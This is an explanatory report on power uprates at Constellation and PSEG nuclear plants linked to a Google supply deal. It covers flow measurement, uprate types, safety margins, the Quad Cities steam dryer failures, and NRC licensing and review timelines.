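Plants originally measured the flow with venturis, narrowed sections of pipe in which the water speeds up and its pressure drops. The size of the drop gives the flow, but deposits build up in the narrow section and distort the reading. To allow for such errors, the NRC used to require owners to analyze a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the core loses its cooling water, as if the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power. Since July 2000, an owner with better instruments has been able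 to use a margin smaller than 2% and apply for a license amendment to raise the reactor's power by the difference.

The better instrument is an ultrasonic flow meter. It sends pulses of sound diagonally across the pipe in both directions, and the pulse that travels with the flow arrives first. If the path has length L and makes an angle θ with the pipe, the water moves at speed v and sound travels through it at speed c, then

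time downstream = L ÷ (c + v cos θ)

time upstream = L ÷ (c − v cos θ)

v = (L ÷ 2 cos θ) × (1 ÷ time downstream − 1 ÷ time upstream).

The speed of sound cancels out of the last line, so the meter does not need a value for it. Adding the two reciprocals instead of subtracting them gives the speed of sound. That speed depends on the water's temperature and pressure, so the meter also gets the feedwater temperature from the same pulses.

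The meters at Braidwood and Byron have eight sound paths in each feedwater pipe, arranged in two crossing planes. Averaging the readings from the two planes cancels the effect of the water's sideways motion as it swirls. The manufacturer calibrated the meters in a laboratory model of each unit's piping because upstream bends affect the flow.

In *Braidwood/Byron MUR Package for Proprietary and Factual Error Review*, Holden (2014) returned the NRC's draft evaluation of the two plants' uprate with corrections from Exelon, which then owned them. The draft gives an uncertainty in thermal power of 0.37% with the new meters. Engineers calculate such a figure by taking the square root of the sum of the squares of independent errors, since the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. For example, errors of 0.3% and 0.2% combine to 0.36%, rather than the 0.5% they would give if added.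 The manufacturer's figure was 0.345%, and Exelon added a little margin.

The new limit follows from the old one:

3,586.6 MWt × 1.02 ≈ 3,658 MWt

3,658 MWt ÷ 1.0037 ≈ 3,645 MWt.

The uprate raises the power the reactor usually produces by 1.6% without raising the highest power it might be producing after allowing for measurement error, so this category of uprate needs little new equipment or analysis. The old venturis stay in place as a backup, and if an ultrasonic meter fails, the plant can hold its power for a limited time before it has to reduce it.

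World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves US plant uprates* (2014) reports that the change would raise each plant's output by 20 MW per reactor, from 2,350 to 2,390 MW.

Measurement uncertainty uprates can add little more power at the plants in the Google deal, because only Quad Cities has not yet had one. A 1.6% increase there would add roughly 15 MW per reactor.

### The stretch uprate at Braidwood and Byron

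Braidwood and Byron were originally limited to 3,411 MWt per reactor. In July 2000 Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), then their owner, applied to raise the limit to 3,586.6 MWt, an increase of about 5%. ComEd's *Request for a License Amendment to Permit Uprated Power Operations* (2000) describes a method in which the turbine draws more steam and the temperature difference across the reactor vessel grows to match.

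In a pressurized water reactor, fission increases partly by itself when the turbine's valves open further. The steam generators boil more water and take more heat from the water that circulates through the reactor, which returns to the core slightly cooler and denser. Denser water is better at slowing neutrons, and slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium, so fission speeds up until the core produces as much heat as the steam generators remove. The pumps move about the same amount of water as before, so each kilogram has to carry more heat, and the temperature rise across the vessel increases from about 34°C to about 36°C.

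The turbine also has to handle the extra steam. ComEd planned to modify the high-pressure turbines at all four reactors, but at Braidwood 2 it expected to receive the license amendment before the outage when it could do the work. It estimated that the reactor would gain about 10 MW at first and about 40 MW after the modifications.

The gains differed between reactors with the same licensed limit. ComEd expected about 70 MW each at Byron 1 and Braidwood 1, which had new steam generators, but only about 40 MW each at Byron 2 and Braidwood 2, which still had their original ones. At an efficiency of 33%, the extra 175.6 MWt would produce 58 MW of electricity. The older steam generators therefore reduced the gain at each of the second units by nearly 20 MW, and they would probably hinder any larger uprate.

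### Extended uprates

An extended uprate affects almost every large component between the fuel and the grid. A 12.4% rise in thermal power is plausible for Limerick's boiling water reactors.

The core has to release 12.4% more energy over a fuel cycle of the same length. To supply it, the operator loads more fresh fuel assemblies at each refueling outage or uses uranium with a higher share of the isotope that splits most easily.

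Fuel limits apply to the hottest rods rather than the average, so engineers also spread power more evenly across the core. If the hottest assembly produces 1.5 times the average and engineers lower that ratio to 1.33, the average can rise by 12.4% while the hottest assembly's output stays the same. They do this by rearranging fresh and used fuel, mixing neutron absorbers into some fuel rods and changing the pattern of control rods. One drawback is that more of the core then runs close to the limit.

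More heat boils more water, so steam and feedwater flows rise by about 12%. Friction in the pipes increases with the square of the flow, so the pumps have to overcome about 26% more of it. At a constant voltage, the generator and main transformer carry about 12% more current, and the heat in their windings also increases by 26%. The condenser and the cooling towers or lake have to remove more waste heat. World Nuclear News lists high-pressure turbines, condensate pumps and their motors, generators and transformers among the equipment that owners modify for an extended uprate.

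Boiling water reactors suit large uprates because their steam goes straight to the turbine, so the owner can keep the reactor at the same pressure and make more steam. In a pressurized water reactor, all the heat has to pass through the walls of the steam generator tubes, and pushing more heat through the same tubes takes a larger temperature difference. Either the reactor's water gets hotter, which brings it closer to boiling, or the steam gets cooler, which lowers its pressure and gives up part of the gain. Larger steam generators solve the problem but are expensive. The disadvantage of a boiling water reactor is that the extra steam rushes through parts inside the reactor vessel.

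### An estimate for Limerick

Limerick's last uprate raised each reactor from 3,458 to 3,515 MWt. The NRC attributes that increase to more accurate measurement of feedwater flow. Before that, a 5% stretch uprate had brought the reactors up from 3,293 MWt. If the practical ceiling is 120% of the original power, each reactor has this much room left:

3,293 MWt × 1.20 ≈ 3,952 MWt

3,952 − 3,515 = 437 MWt

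437 MWt × 0.34 ≈ 149 MW of electricity.

The two reactors together would gain about 297 MW, most of the 343 MW attributed to Limerick. This estimate does not come from an application by Constellation. It assumes an efficiency of 34%, slightly better than Limerick's present 33%.

The other 46 MW could come from better turbines or a slightly higher thermal limit. Better turbines would have to raise the whole plant's efficiency to about 33.7%, a smaller improvement than Constellation expects at Byron. Peach Bottom reached a thermal limit of 4,016 MWt per reactor, nearly 122% of its original power, because its owner added a measurement uncertainty uprate on top of an extended one. Limerick already has accurate flow meters, and with the same limit and an efficiency of 34%, it would gain about 341 MW.

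In either case, the cooling towers would have to remove about 288 MW more waste heat per reactor, the part of the extra 437 MWt that is not converted to electricity at 34% efficiency.

By similar arithmetic, LaSalle may be due for an extended uprate. If Constellation counts the 158 MW from new turbines at Byron and Braidwood toward the Illinois total, 292 MW remain, almost exactly what LaSalle would gain at 120% of its original thermal power. The match may be a coincidence, since an uprate that large would leave almost nothing for Quad Cities.

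### What happens to the safety margins

A safety margin is the gap between the worst result an analysis predicts and the limit the NRC allows. Higher power reduces several of these margins unless the owner makes other changes.

The first concern is keeping the fuel covered by water. In a pressurized water reactor, small bubbles form on the hottest rods and carry heat away efficiently. If too many form, they merge into a film of steam, which insulates the rod and lets its temperature jump. To measure the safety margin, engineers divide the heat flow that would create this film by the actual heat flow. According to the ComEd application, the lowest ratio the license then allowed at Byron and Braidwood was 1.25. A ratio of 1.60 before the stretch uprate would fall to about 1.52 if nothing else changed. ComEd also asked the NRC to raise the minimum flow of water through the reactor from 371,400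 to 380,900 gallons per minute, which helps keep the ratio above the limit. In a boiling water reactor, the corresponding danger is that the film of water on a rod dries out, and engineers track it with a similar ratio.

At the higher power, the fuel begins a loss-of-coolant accident with more stored heat. The emergency pumps have to restore cooling before the metal tubes around the fuel reach 1,204°C. Near that temperature, the metal reacts quickly with steam, producing hydrogen and more heat. The owner recalculates the accident at the higher power for a range of pipe breaks.

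The escaping steam also raises the pressure in the containment, the thick-walled building around the reactor. The containments at Byron and Braidwood are designed for up to 50 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. The calculated peak pressures fell with each uprate, even though the reactors were to run at higher power. The figures for the stretch uprate come from ComEd's application, and those for the 2014 uprate come from a second part of the draft that Holden returned.

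| Accident | Uprate | Previous peak | New peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of coolant, Units 1 | Stretch | 47.8 psi | 42.8 psi |
| Loss of coolant, Units 2 | Stretch | 44.4 psi | 38.4 psi |
| Steam line break, Units 1 | Measurement uncertainty | 39.3 psi | 34.6 psi |
| Steam line break, Units 2 | Measurement uncertainty | 38.3 psi | 31.4 psi |

Starting with more heat does not make a reactor accident milder. ComEd used newer methods to calculate how much energy would escape, and Exelon later changed some of the operating conditions used in the steam line analysis. Such changes are legitimate if the old calculations were needlessly pessimistic, but they make it hard to tell from the results alone how much physical margin an uprate has used. Pessimistic assumptions are also partly meant to cover effects that nobody has thought of.

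For the stretch uprate, NRC staff independently calculated the radiation doses from six kinds of accident at 3,658.3 MWt, or 102% of the new limit, and found them acceptable (Wilson, 2001, *Safety Evaluation for Proposed Power Uprates for Byron Station*). For the 2014 uprate, Exelon had to revise its analysis of a broken steam generator tube because the existing analysis showed an "unacceptably small" margin before the steam generator overfilled with water, according to the draft evaluation.

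Radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat after fission stops. This decay heat increases roughly in line with the power at which the reactor was running, and an hour after shutdown it is about 1.3% of full power. At Limerick that would be about 51 MW per reactor at 3,952 MWt, compared with 46 MW today, and the emergency cooling systems would have to remove the extra heat.

In a boiling water reactor, much of the heat from an accident ends up in a large pool inside the containment. Emergency pumps draw water from this pool to cool the core. If the water at a pump's inlet is too warm for its pressure, it starts to boil, and the pump loses flow and may be damaged. Raising the pool's temperature from 80°C to 85°C, for example, reduces the usable pressure at the inlet by about 10 kilopascals, the same as lowering the pool's surface by 1.1 meters. Some owners have relied on the pressure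 that the accident creates in the containment to make up for such a loss, but a leak in the containment could then disable the pumps as well. Better heat exchangers can keep the pool cooler instead.

Faster flow also shakes equipment harder. John Hosler of the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, told Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating* (2010) that the load from turbulence rises with the square of the steam's speed. A 20% uprate can therefore increase that load by 44%. At Quad Cities, vibration caused damage that neither the owner nor the NRC had foreseen.

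### The steam dryers at Quad Cities

Steam leaving the core of a boiling water reactor carries water droplets. Separators above the core remove most of them. The steam then passes through a dryer, a large assembly of welded steel plates at the top of the reactor vessel, which catches nearly all the rest. The dryer has no moving parts and no role in stopping an accident, but it has to stay intact because fragments could damage more important equipment.

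The NRC approved an increase from 2,511 to 2,957 MWt at both Quad Cities reactors in December 2001. Unit 2 restarted on March 5, 2002, after an outage to prepare it for the uprate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Snap, Crackle, & Pop* (2004), a critical account by the nuclear engineer David Lochbaum, describes the vibration problems that followed. Operators shut the reactor down on March 29 because vibration had caused leaks in the turbine's control system. During the restart in April, vibration broke a drain line on one of the main steam pipes. Insulation and some of the vibration monitors had also fallen off the pipes.

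The dryer failed in June. The NRC (2003) traced the failure in a special inspection report by following the moisture in the steam. Moisture is normally about 0.03% by weight at this reactor, but it reached 0.30% on June 8 and 0.74% on June 20, when operators cut power to the old maximum. They shut the reactor down on July 11 after the flows in the four steam pipes diverged. A quarter-inch steel plate on the dryer had broken, and steam had carried pieces of it as far as a screen in front of the turbine.

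Exelon concluded that the plate had failed from fatigue, in which metal cracks after many repeated small loads. Pressure pulses in the steam, about 180 per second, had matched the plate's natural frequency and made it vibrate violently. The company installed plates twice as thick, which have a different natural frequency, and Unit 2 was back at its uprated power on July 23.

The repair held, but another part of the same dryer failed the next spring. A sample on May 1, 2003, showed high moisture, which the plant's chemists attributed to radioactive antimony in the sample. Moisture kept rising over the following weeks. Operators reduced power on May 28 and shut the reactor down in June. The inspectors describe a 9-foot crack in the dryer's outer hood, along with broken internal braces.

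This time, engineers suspected slower pulses, below 50 per second, because the hood's natural frequency was 24 vibrations per second. They replaced the damaged sections with inch-thick steel, which raised the frequency to 67, and added parts to smooth the flow of steam. The NRC's inspectors judged the repair adequate for at least the rest of that fuel cycle. But the search for the cause was incomplete, and the inspectors could not explain why only Unit 2 had had such failures.

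The inspectors also criticized the reasoning for keeping the reactor running in May. The plant's engineers did not expect large fragments to break off, because they assumed that any new damage resembled the damage of 2002. Exelon's corporate engineers thought that a different kind of failure might be under way and that loose pieces were becoming more likely. The two groups approved the evaluation without resolving this disagreement.

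Unit 1 showed the same symptoms in October 2003. After it shut down on November 12, workers found that a piece of the dryer up to 6.5 by 9 inches and half an inch thick was missing, according to a notice the NRC (2004) sent to reactor owners. They didn't find the piece during that outage, but marks on a pump that circulates water through the core suggested that it had passed through the pump and settled at the bottom of the reactor vessel. Exelon judged that the reactor could run safely with the metal still inside and restarted it on November 29.

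Vibration had also damaged a relief valve on a steam line. This was more serious because operators may need such valves to lower the reactor's pressure in an accident. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small line had broken off and would have kept the valve from opening. The license allowed the reactor to run for 14 days in that condition, but it had run for nearly 110.

In spring 2004, workers found new cracks in Unit 2's dryer, some of them in plates that Exelon had added the year before. The company decided to replace the dryers at both reactors.

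Instruments on Unit 2's new dryer and steam pipes helped identify the source of the pulses. Exelon's engineers report in *Quad Cities Unit 2 Main Steam Line Acoustic Source Identification* that the largest pulses came from the standpipes, short side pipes that connect the relief and safety valves to the main steam lines. Steam flowing past the mouth of a standpipe sheds small whirls, or vortices, at a rate that rises with the steam's speed. At the right rate, the vortices make the steam inside the standpipe resonate, much as blowing across the top of a bottle produces a note.

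A pipe open at one end and closed at the other resonates at a frequency equal to the speed of sound divided by four times its length. Sound travels at about 490 meters per second in this steam, so for a standpipe 0.7 meters long,

490 m/s ÷ (4 × 0.7 m) = 175 vibrations per second.

If the vortices formed 150 times a second at the original power, a 17.8% increase in steam speed would raise the rate to about 177 times a second, almost exactly the standpipe's natural frequency. The resulting pressure waves would travel back up the steam lines and strike the dryer. The standpipe length and starting rate are illustrative, but they show how a reactor could run for 30 years without this problem and then begin to damage itself after a modest increase in flow.

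Exelon fitted the standpipes with acoustic side branches, small attached chambers that change the resonant frequency and contain sound-absorbing material. These removed most of the force that had been breaking the parts that were strengthened with thicker plates in 2002 and 2003. Vibration loads at full uprated power were then lower than they had been at the original power.

### The critics' case and the industry's reply

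Lochbaum called the Quad Cities uprate an experiment. In its reports, Exelon blamed the first two dryer failures on the industry's lack of experience with such vibration, and Lochbaum argued that the NRC should not have let owners gain that experience by running their reactors. He also quoted a March 2004 NRC memo, which said that Exelon's solution still relied "primarily on questionable analyses". He mainly feared that vibration had disabled other emergency equipment and that no one would notice until an accident.

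The NRC considered it very unlikely that loose pieces of a dryer would prevent a safe shutdown. This judgment addresses the concern about the dryer better than the one about the relief valve. The same notice says that when owners and the agency prepared for higher power, they had paid less attention to parts without a safety function and to small components of safety equipment. It also says that pressurized water reactors could have similar problems.

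The agency's outside advisers had also focused on the wrong risk. According to an NRC transcript, John Sieber recalled at a later meeting of the advisory committee that members had worried mostly that the higher flow might speed up corrosion, rather than about vibration and cracking.

Hosler replied for the industry in 2010 that the events at Quad Cities had not recurred elsewhere. Significant fatigue cracking in dryers was rare, he said, and the NRC now required detailed analysis and testing of the dryer for any uprate above 2%. Vermont Yankee and Hope Creek had carried out uprates with their existing dryers. Before a plant raises its power, engineers can also use the length and diameter of the standpipes to predict whether a resonance is likely.

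This is a good answer to the specific problem of resonating standpipes. Lochbaum's broader point, that higher flow can cause damage nobody has thought to analyze, is harder to dismiss, because that happened at Quad Cities in 2002. The best protection is to raise power in steps, with instruments on the steam lines, and to stop if the vibration exceeds what engineers predicted. Quad Cities needed this precaution even with its replacement dryers. Exelon told the NRC that measurements during their start-up had shown that it needed to do more detailed analysis before it could confirm the new dryers were strong enough for full uprated power.

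The results from Quad Cities are only a partial guide for Limerick. NRC inspectors noted that small differences in steam line layout change both the frequency and the strength of the pulses, and that tests on the square-hooded dryers at Quad Cities might not apply to dryers of another shape. Constellation will need measurements from Limerick's own steam lines.

Engineers will also have to watch the jet pumps, which drive water through the core of a boiling water reactor. Hosler said that most uprates leave the flow through the core unchanged, but the extra steam bubbles resist that flow and raise the pressure inside the pumps. In some conditions, water leaking through a joint in the pump can then cause strong vibration. But few of the plants with significant jet pump damage had carried out uprates, so higher power is at most one cause among several.

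## Approvals from the NRC and water regulators

Constellation can install a new turbine without NRC approval if the change passes a set of safety tests, but it needs a license amendment to run a reactor above its licensed thermal power. The turbine work at Byron and Braidwood can therefore go ahead without an amendment. The increases in thermal power at Limerick and Salem, and probably at LaSalle, depend on applications that the owners were still preparing in mid-2026.

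### What needs a license amendment

Section 50.90 of the NRC's regulations tells owners how to apply for a license amendment.

Section 50.59 covers changes to a plant that leave the license and its technical specifications (the operating limits attached to it) as they are. The owner compares the change with the plant's safety analysis. It needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

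- raise the frequency of an accident, or the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, by more than a minimal amount
- make the consequences of such an accident or malfunction more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for the fuel's metal tubes, the reactor's cooling system or the containment
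- depart from a calculation method on which the safety analysis relies.

If none of these applies, the owner can make the change. It keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

The main concern with a turbine is that its rotor, a heavy shaft turning 1,800 times a minute, could burst and throw pieces into safety equipment. Engineers also check how the reactor would respond if the new turbine suddenly stopped taking steam. Modern rotors, often machined from a single forging, are usually less prone to cracking than old ones with separate discs, so a replacement at the same thermal power can often pass.

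The owner applies the tests itself, and NRC inspectors later check a sample of the evaluations. This arrangement has failed before. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant largely under section 50.59. A tube in one of the new generators leaked in January 2012, inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the company closed the plant the next year.

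Some changes, such as Limerick's new digital controls, need an amendment even though they add no power. The rules apply as follows to the work that is known or likely at the six plants.

| Plant | Known or likely change | NRC approval |
|---|---|---|
| Byron and Braidwood | New turbines, same thermal power | None, if the change passes the section 50.59 tests |
| LaSalle | Probably an extended uprate | Amendment for each reactor |
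| Quad Cities | Possibly a measurement uncertainty uprate | Amendment for each reactor |
| Limerick | Extended uprate | Amendment for each reactor |
| Salem | Stretch uprate | Amendment for each reactor |

Constellation has to file the applications for the plants it operates, but PSEG operates Salem and will file there. Google's contract for part of Salem's output therefore depends on an application by PSEG, which did not sign the contract.

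### From application to higher power

After an owner applies, NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review. This step took 31 to 48 days for six recent applications involving new reactors, according to dates in the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). The NRC counts its target review times only from the date staff accept the application.

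The NRC then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The NRC's *Monthly Notice; Applications and Amendments to Facility Operating Licenses and Combined Licenses* (2026) shows the process for routine changes, such as a request to reword Limerick's rules for measuring air temperature inside the containment. The public has 30 days to comment. Anyone whose interests the change may affect has 60 days to request a hearing, and states, local governments and Native American tribes can also ask to take part. A petitioner must raise a specific dispute, called a contention, that the NRC's judges find admissible.

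The notice also includes a proposed finding on whether the amendment involves "no significant hazards consideration". To make this finding, the NRC has to conclude that the change would not

1. significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident that the owner has already analyzed,
2. create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident, or
3. significantly reduce a margin of safety.

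Despite its name, the finding mainly determines when a hearing takes place. If the NRC makes the finding, it can issue the amendment and put it into effect while a hearing request is pending, then hold any hearing afterward. In March 2006, for example, the NRC approved a 20% uprate at the Vermont Yankee plant before it had resolved opponents' objections. Without the finding, the hearing normally comes first. For a large uprate, the third condition is the easiest to dispute, since higher power can reduce some safety margins.

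During the technical review, NRC specialists read the owner's analyses, send written questions and sometimes run their own calculations, as they did for the radiation doses at Byron and Braidwood in 2001. Questions can add months to the review if the owner has to redo an analysis. For extended uprates, the NRC has usually consulted its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts.

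The NRC staff consider environmental effects separately. Most license amendments fall into categories that the NRC has already judged to have no significant effect, so they need no individual assessment. But the agency has generally prepared an assessment for extended uprates, covering waste heat, water use and radioactive releases. It may also have to consult federal wildlife agencies about endangered species. The agency said in its *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) that if the normal consultation process would delay an energy project, it would use emergency consultation rules wherever the law allows.

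The staff explain their conclusions in a safety evaluation that accompanies the amendment. The NRC can attach conditions to its approval. For large uprates at boiling water reactors, it has required owners to raise power in steps, compare the vibration at each step with the predicted limits and send the results to the agency before going higher. The amendment permits the owner to run the reactor at the new power, but the owner still has to install any equipment the higher power requires.

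### How the review depends on the type of uprate

For a measurement uncertainty uprate, owners follow a 2002 NRC notice, RIS 2002-03. They describe the new flow meters, calculate the remaining error in thermal power, and identify which existing accident analyses cover the new power level. Many do, because engineers performed them at 102% of the old limit, so the owner has to redo only the others.

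NRC staff review extended uprates under a much longer standard, RS-001, published in 2003. It covers more than a dozen technical areas, including materials, electrical systems, the containment, the reactor, radiation doses, operators' tasks and the plan for testing at higher power. Stretch uprates have no comparable standard, so reviewers use the relevant parts of RS-001 and look at earlier approvals.

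The NRC aims to finish its safety evaluation within six months of accepting an application for a measurement uncertainty uprate, nine months for a stretch uprate and 12 months for an extended one.

An extended uprate may need other approvals, such as for a new fuel design or a new method of analyzing accidents. If the NRC issues several approvals as a bundle, the target review time for the bundle is the longest of the individual targets. Three 12-month reviews would then take one year instead of the three they would take in sequence. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group, describes this approach in *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, a summary of meetings with NRC staff in December 2025. Owners can also submit linked applications whose review periods overlap. NEI expects the two methods to bring uprates into service years earlier.

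At the same meetings, the staff presented a draft plan to sort the technical areas of each application into "bins" by how much review each needs. Staff would quickly check a familiar calculation that uses an approved method and review anything new in detail. More than 75 people took part in a workshop on the plan in May 2026, and the NRC expected to finish its recommendations on uprate reviews by the end of September.

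Limerick and LaSalle may be able to skip one accident analysis. In a severe loss-of-coolant accident, a fuel rod can burst and release crumbled fuel. NEI reports that boiling water reactors will not have to analyze this problem for an uprate to less than 122% of their original power if they keep their existing type of fuel, stay within a limit on how long it is used, and have a certain expanded operating range for power and water flow.

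### Where the applications stand

The NRC asks owners when they plan to apply so that it can have enough reviewers ready. The March 2026 version of its *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* lists applications expected for 32 reactors by 2032. These uprates would add about 2,420 MW of electricity, and more than half of the applications are due in 2027. The list gives that year's total as 16, but the individual entries add up to 17, probably because the total wasn't updated after the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas moved its application from 2026 to 2027.

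The NRC's list does not identify Limerick, LaSalle or Quad Cities because Constellation keeps the names of its plants confidential. The company's first application, for an extended uprate, is due in the fourth quarter of 2026. The March version of the list has one entry for that quarter, while the July 2025 version had two. The yearly summary still includes two extended uprates in 2026, with a combined increase of 1,014 MWt. The second entry was probably left out by mistake, since an application for two identical reactors at one plant would explain both versions.

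The size of the increase offers a clue to which plant it is. Two reactors sharing 1,014 MWt would gain 507 MWt each. Limerick and LaSalle fit best among the plants in the Google deal. If both plants went as far above their original power as Peach Bottom has, the increases would be

Limerick: 2 × (4,016 − 3,515) = 1,002 MWt

LaSalle: 2 × (4,053 − 3,546) = 1,014 MWt.

Limerick is the more likely candidate based on the electrical figures, although LaSalle matches exactly. The NRC converts the 1,014 MWt to about 335 MW, close to the 340 MW that Constellation announced for Limerick in 2025. A 335 MW gain at LaSalle would leave only 115 MW of the Illinois total for the other three plants, less than the 158 MW that Constellation expects from the new turbines at Byron and Braidwood alone. This conclusion assumes that the turbine work is part of the Google deal.

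The NRC's reports through June 2026 mention no uprate application for Limerick, LaSalle or Salem. In June, the agency did not expect to finish the initial acceptance check of an uprate application before the end of the year, although it had scheduled such checks for several license renewals. This suggests that Constellation will apply late in the fourth quarter. If it applies on December 31, 2026, and acceptance takes six weeks, the target for the safety evaluation would be mid-February 2028.

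PSEG has said it expects to apply for stretch uprates at both Salem reactors in the second quarter of 2027. If the NRC accepts the applications that summer, its nine-month target would fall in the spring of 2028.

According to the Salem entries, both reactors there are due for uprates, so the one missing from the Google deal is more likely to be in Illinois. A 7% increase, about the most that counts as a stretch uprate, would add 484 MWt at Salem, or about 160 MW of electricity. If the 97 MW in the Google deal is only Constellation's share of a 226 MW gain, the remaining 66 MW would have to come from better turbines and related equipment. This would require an efficiency gain of about 0.9 percentage points, slightly less than Constellation expects at Byron.

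Constellation plans to apply for five measurement uncertainty uprates in 2027, two in the first quarter, two in the second and one in the fourth. That schedule would fit the two reactors at Dresden, the two at Quad Cities and the one at Clinton, none of which has had such an uprate. The company also plans to apply for further extended uprates in late 2027, 2028 and 2030. If it applied at the end of 2030, the NRC's decision would be due early in 2032, leaving little time to meet the deadline in the Google deal.

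### Review times, past and present

The NRC's current targets are ambitious compared with most of its reviews since 2010, but not compared with those of 2000 and 2001. The times in this table run from application to approval, so they include the acceptance check, which the targets leave out.

| Plant | Type of uprate | Application | Approval | Time taken | Current target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
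| Byron and Braidwood | Stretch | July 2000 | May 2001 | 10 months | 9 months |
| Quad Cities | Extended | December 2000 | December 2001 | 12 months | 12 months |
| LaSalle | Measurement uncertainty | January 2010 | September 2010 | 8 months | 6 months |
| Limerick | Measurement uncertainty | March 2010 | April 2011 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Byron and Braidwood | Measurement uncertainty | June 2011 | February 2014 | 32 months | 6 months |
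| Peach Bottom | Extended | September 2012 | August 2014 | 23 months | 12 months |

The review for Byron and Braidwood took the longest, even though the increase was one of the smallest, because the owner had to revise its analysis of a steam generator tube rupture. The type of uprate is therefore an unreliable guide to how long a review will take.

Congress and the president have pressed the NRC to work faster. The ADVANCE Act, signed in July 2024, required the agency to make licensing more efficient and changed how it reports on missed targets. In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which calls for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and for fixed deadlines in place of nonbinding targets. The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one can keep running. It also calls for a deadline for uprate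 decisions but doesn't specify its length.

The NRC adopted its current targets on the day of the order. They are about 47% shorter on average than the previous ones and apply to the safety evaluation rather than the final decision. The agency has left binding deadlines to a later rule. Since October 2026 it has also capped the fees it charges for each review. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* lists other measures, such as drafting safety evaluations earlier and using Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to search for precedents and compare documents.

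Several rule changes in 2026 could affect the Google uprates:

- **Hearings.** A hearing used to wait until the staff had finished their technical review. Under a rule that the NRC completed in October, it will start as soon as practicable after the agency admits a contention. The NRC aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to an agency release in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The rule was due to take effect in early December, in time for Constellation's first application.
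- **Outside experts.** In November the NRC announced a rule that focuses the advisory committee on new technologies and other significant safety issues, as described in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). NEI had already reported that the staff expected the committee to skip most uprates, except perhaps the first ones and any with unusual features.
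- **Environmental reviews.** The NRC proposed a major rewrite of its environmental rules in July, according to Patel (2026), in *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal*.
- **Reactor regulations.** A broader proposal would remove requirements that the NRC considers outdated and rely more on estimates of risk. It would apply to existing plants as well as new ones, reports Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. The NRC had planned to include rules for fuel containing more than 5% uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. Such fuel could help a reactor run at higher power without refueling more often.

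### The case for faster reviews and the concerns

A slow review of a 340 MW uprate loses about 223,000 megawatt-hours of output for each month of delay, assuming a 90% capacity factor. If the owner misses a refueling outage while waiting for approval, the delay can grow to 18 months or two years.

The recent results that supporters cite come from new reactors and license renewals. The NRC completed no uprate reviews between April and June 2026 and did not expect to complete any before the end of the year. In *Nuclear Executive Orders*, the trade group NEI says the NRC "completes reviews more efficiently than ever". For example, the safety review of TerraPower's new reactor in Wyoming took 18 months instead of the planned 27. The NRC says the hearing rule leaves its safety standards unchanged.

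The NRC may not have enough staff to meet its shorter review targets unless its simpler procedures save a great deal of work. In the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year, the agency hired 72 people and lost 357, a net loss of 285, when it expected to use about 2,450 full-time positions that year. The largest group of uprate applications will arrive in 2027, alongside applications for new reactors.

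The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a policy research group, broadly accepts the aim of building more nuclear capacity but warns that reforms have to last, since investors need decades to recover their money. If a court or a later administration overturns a rule, an owner could end up worse off than under a slower review. Peach Bottom had a similar reversal in 2022, when the NRC took back the 20 extra years it had granted the plant, pending a new environmental review. The original review had relied on a study that did not cover operation for that long.

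Starting hearings earlier also has a drawback for the public, because opponents may have to prepare their case before they can read the staff's safety evaluation, which could reveal weaknesses in the application.

The main safety concern is that the NRC could miss a problem, as it did at Quad Cities. It reviewed that uprate in 12 months, its present target, and missed the vibration problem. More time might not have helped, because neither the staff nor their advisers were looking for it. But sorting topics by how much review they seem to need is risky, because in 2001 the steam dryers would probably have been given only a quick check.

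A 12-month review is easier to justify for Limerick than it was for Quad Cities. NRC staff can save time by using their experience with Peach Bottom's uprate and with steam dryers, as long as they can still extend the review when a result does not fit that experience.

### License renewals the contract will need

Fulfilling Google's contract would also require the NRC to renew nearly all the reactors' licenses. Twenty years of output starting between 2028 and 2032 would end between 2048 and 2052, after those licenses expire. Only Limerick 2, licensed until 2049, could complete 20 years under its current license, and its uprate would have to start by 2029.

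According to Industrial Info Resources, the six plants have already had one 20-year extension and need a second, called a subsequent license renewal, to run for 80 years in total. The owner must show that it can manage aging in parts such as the reactor vessel, cables and concrete. The review must also cover the effects of an uprate, because higher power usually exposes the vessel to more neutrons, which gradually make its steel more brittle.

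Quad Cities is the most urgent case because its licenses expire first. If an owner applies for renewal at least five years before expiry, the old license stays in force until the NRC decides. For Quad Cities, that deadline is December 2027. The plant was not on the public list of planned renewals in the NRC's May 2026 report, but that list omits confidential plans. Salem was on the list, though PSEG has more time there because the first of its licenses expires in 2036.

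Constellation's Calvert Cliffs plant has the same problem. Its licenses expire in 2034 and 2036, but its new contract with Amazon also lasts 20 years, according to *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026).

The NRC is likely to approve these renewals if the plants stay in good condition. By December 2025 it had renewed the licenses of 97 reactors once and approved a second renewal for 13. It approved several more in spring 2026, including those for Robinson 2 in South Carolina and the two Hatch reactors in Georgia. Constellation has obtained a second renewal for Dresden, whose two reactors can now run until 2049 and 2051.

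The review costs little compared with an uprate. The NRC aims to spend less than 14,000 staff hours on a good application, or about $4.5 million at its 2025 rate of $318 an hour. Replacing or repairing equipment so that it can last another 20 years costs more. A long contract with Google makes that spending easier to justify, but the NRC does not consider a plant's customers when it judges safety.

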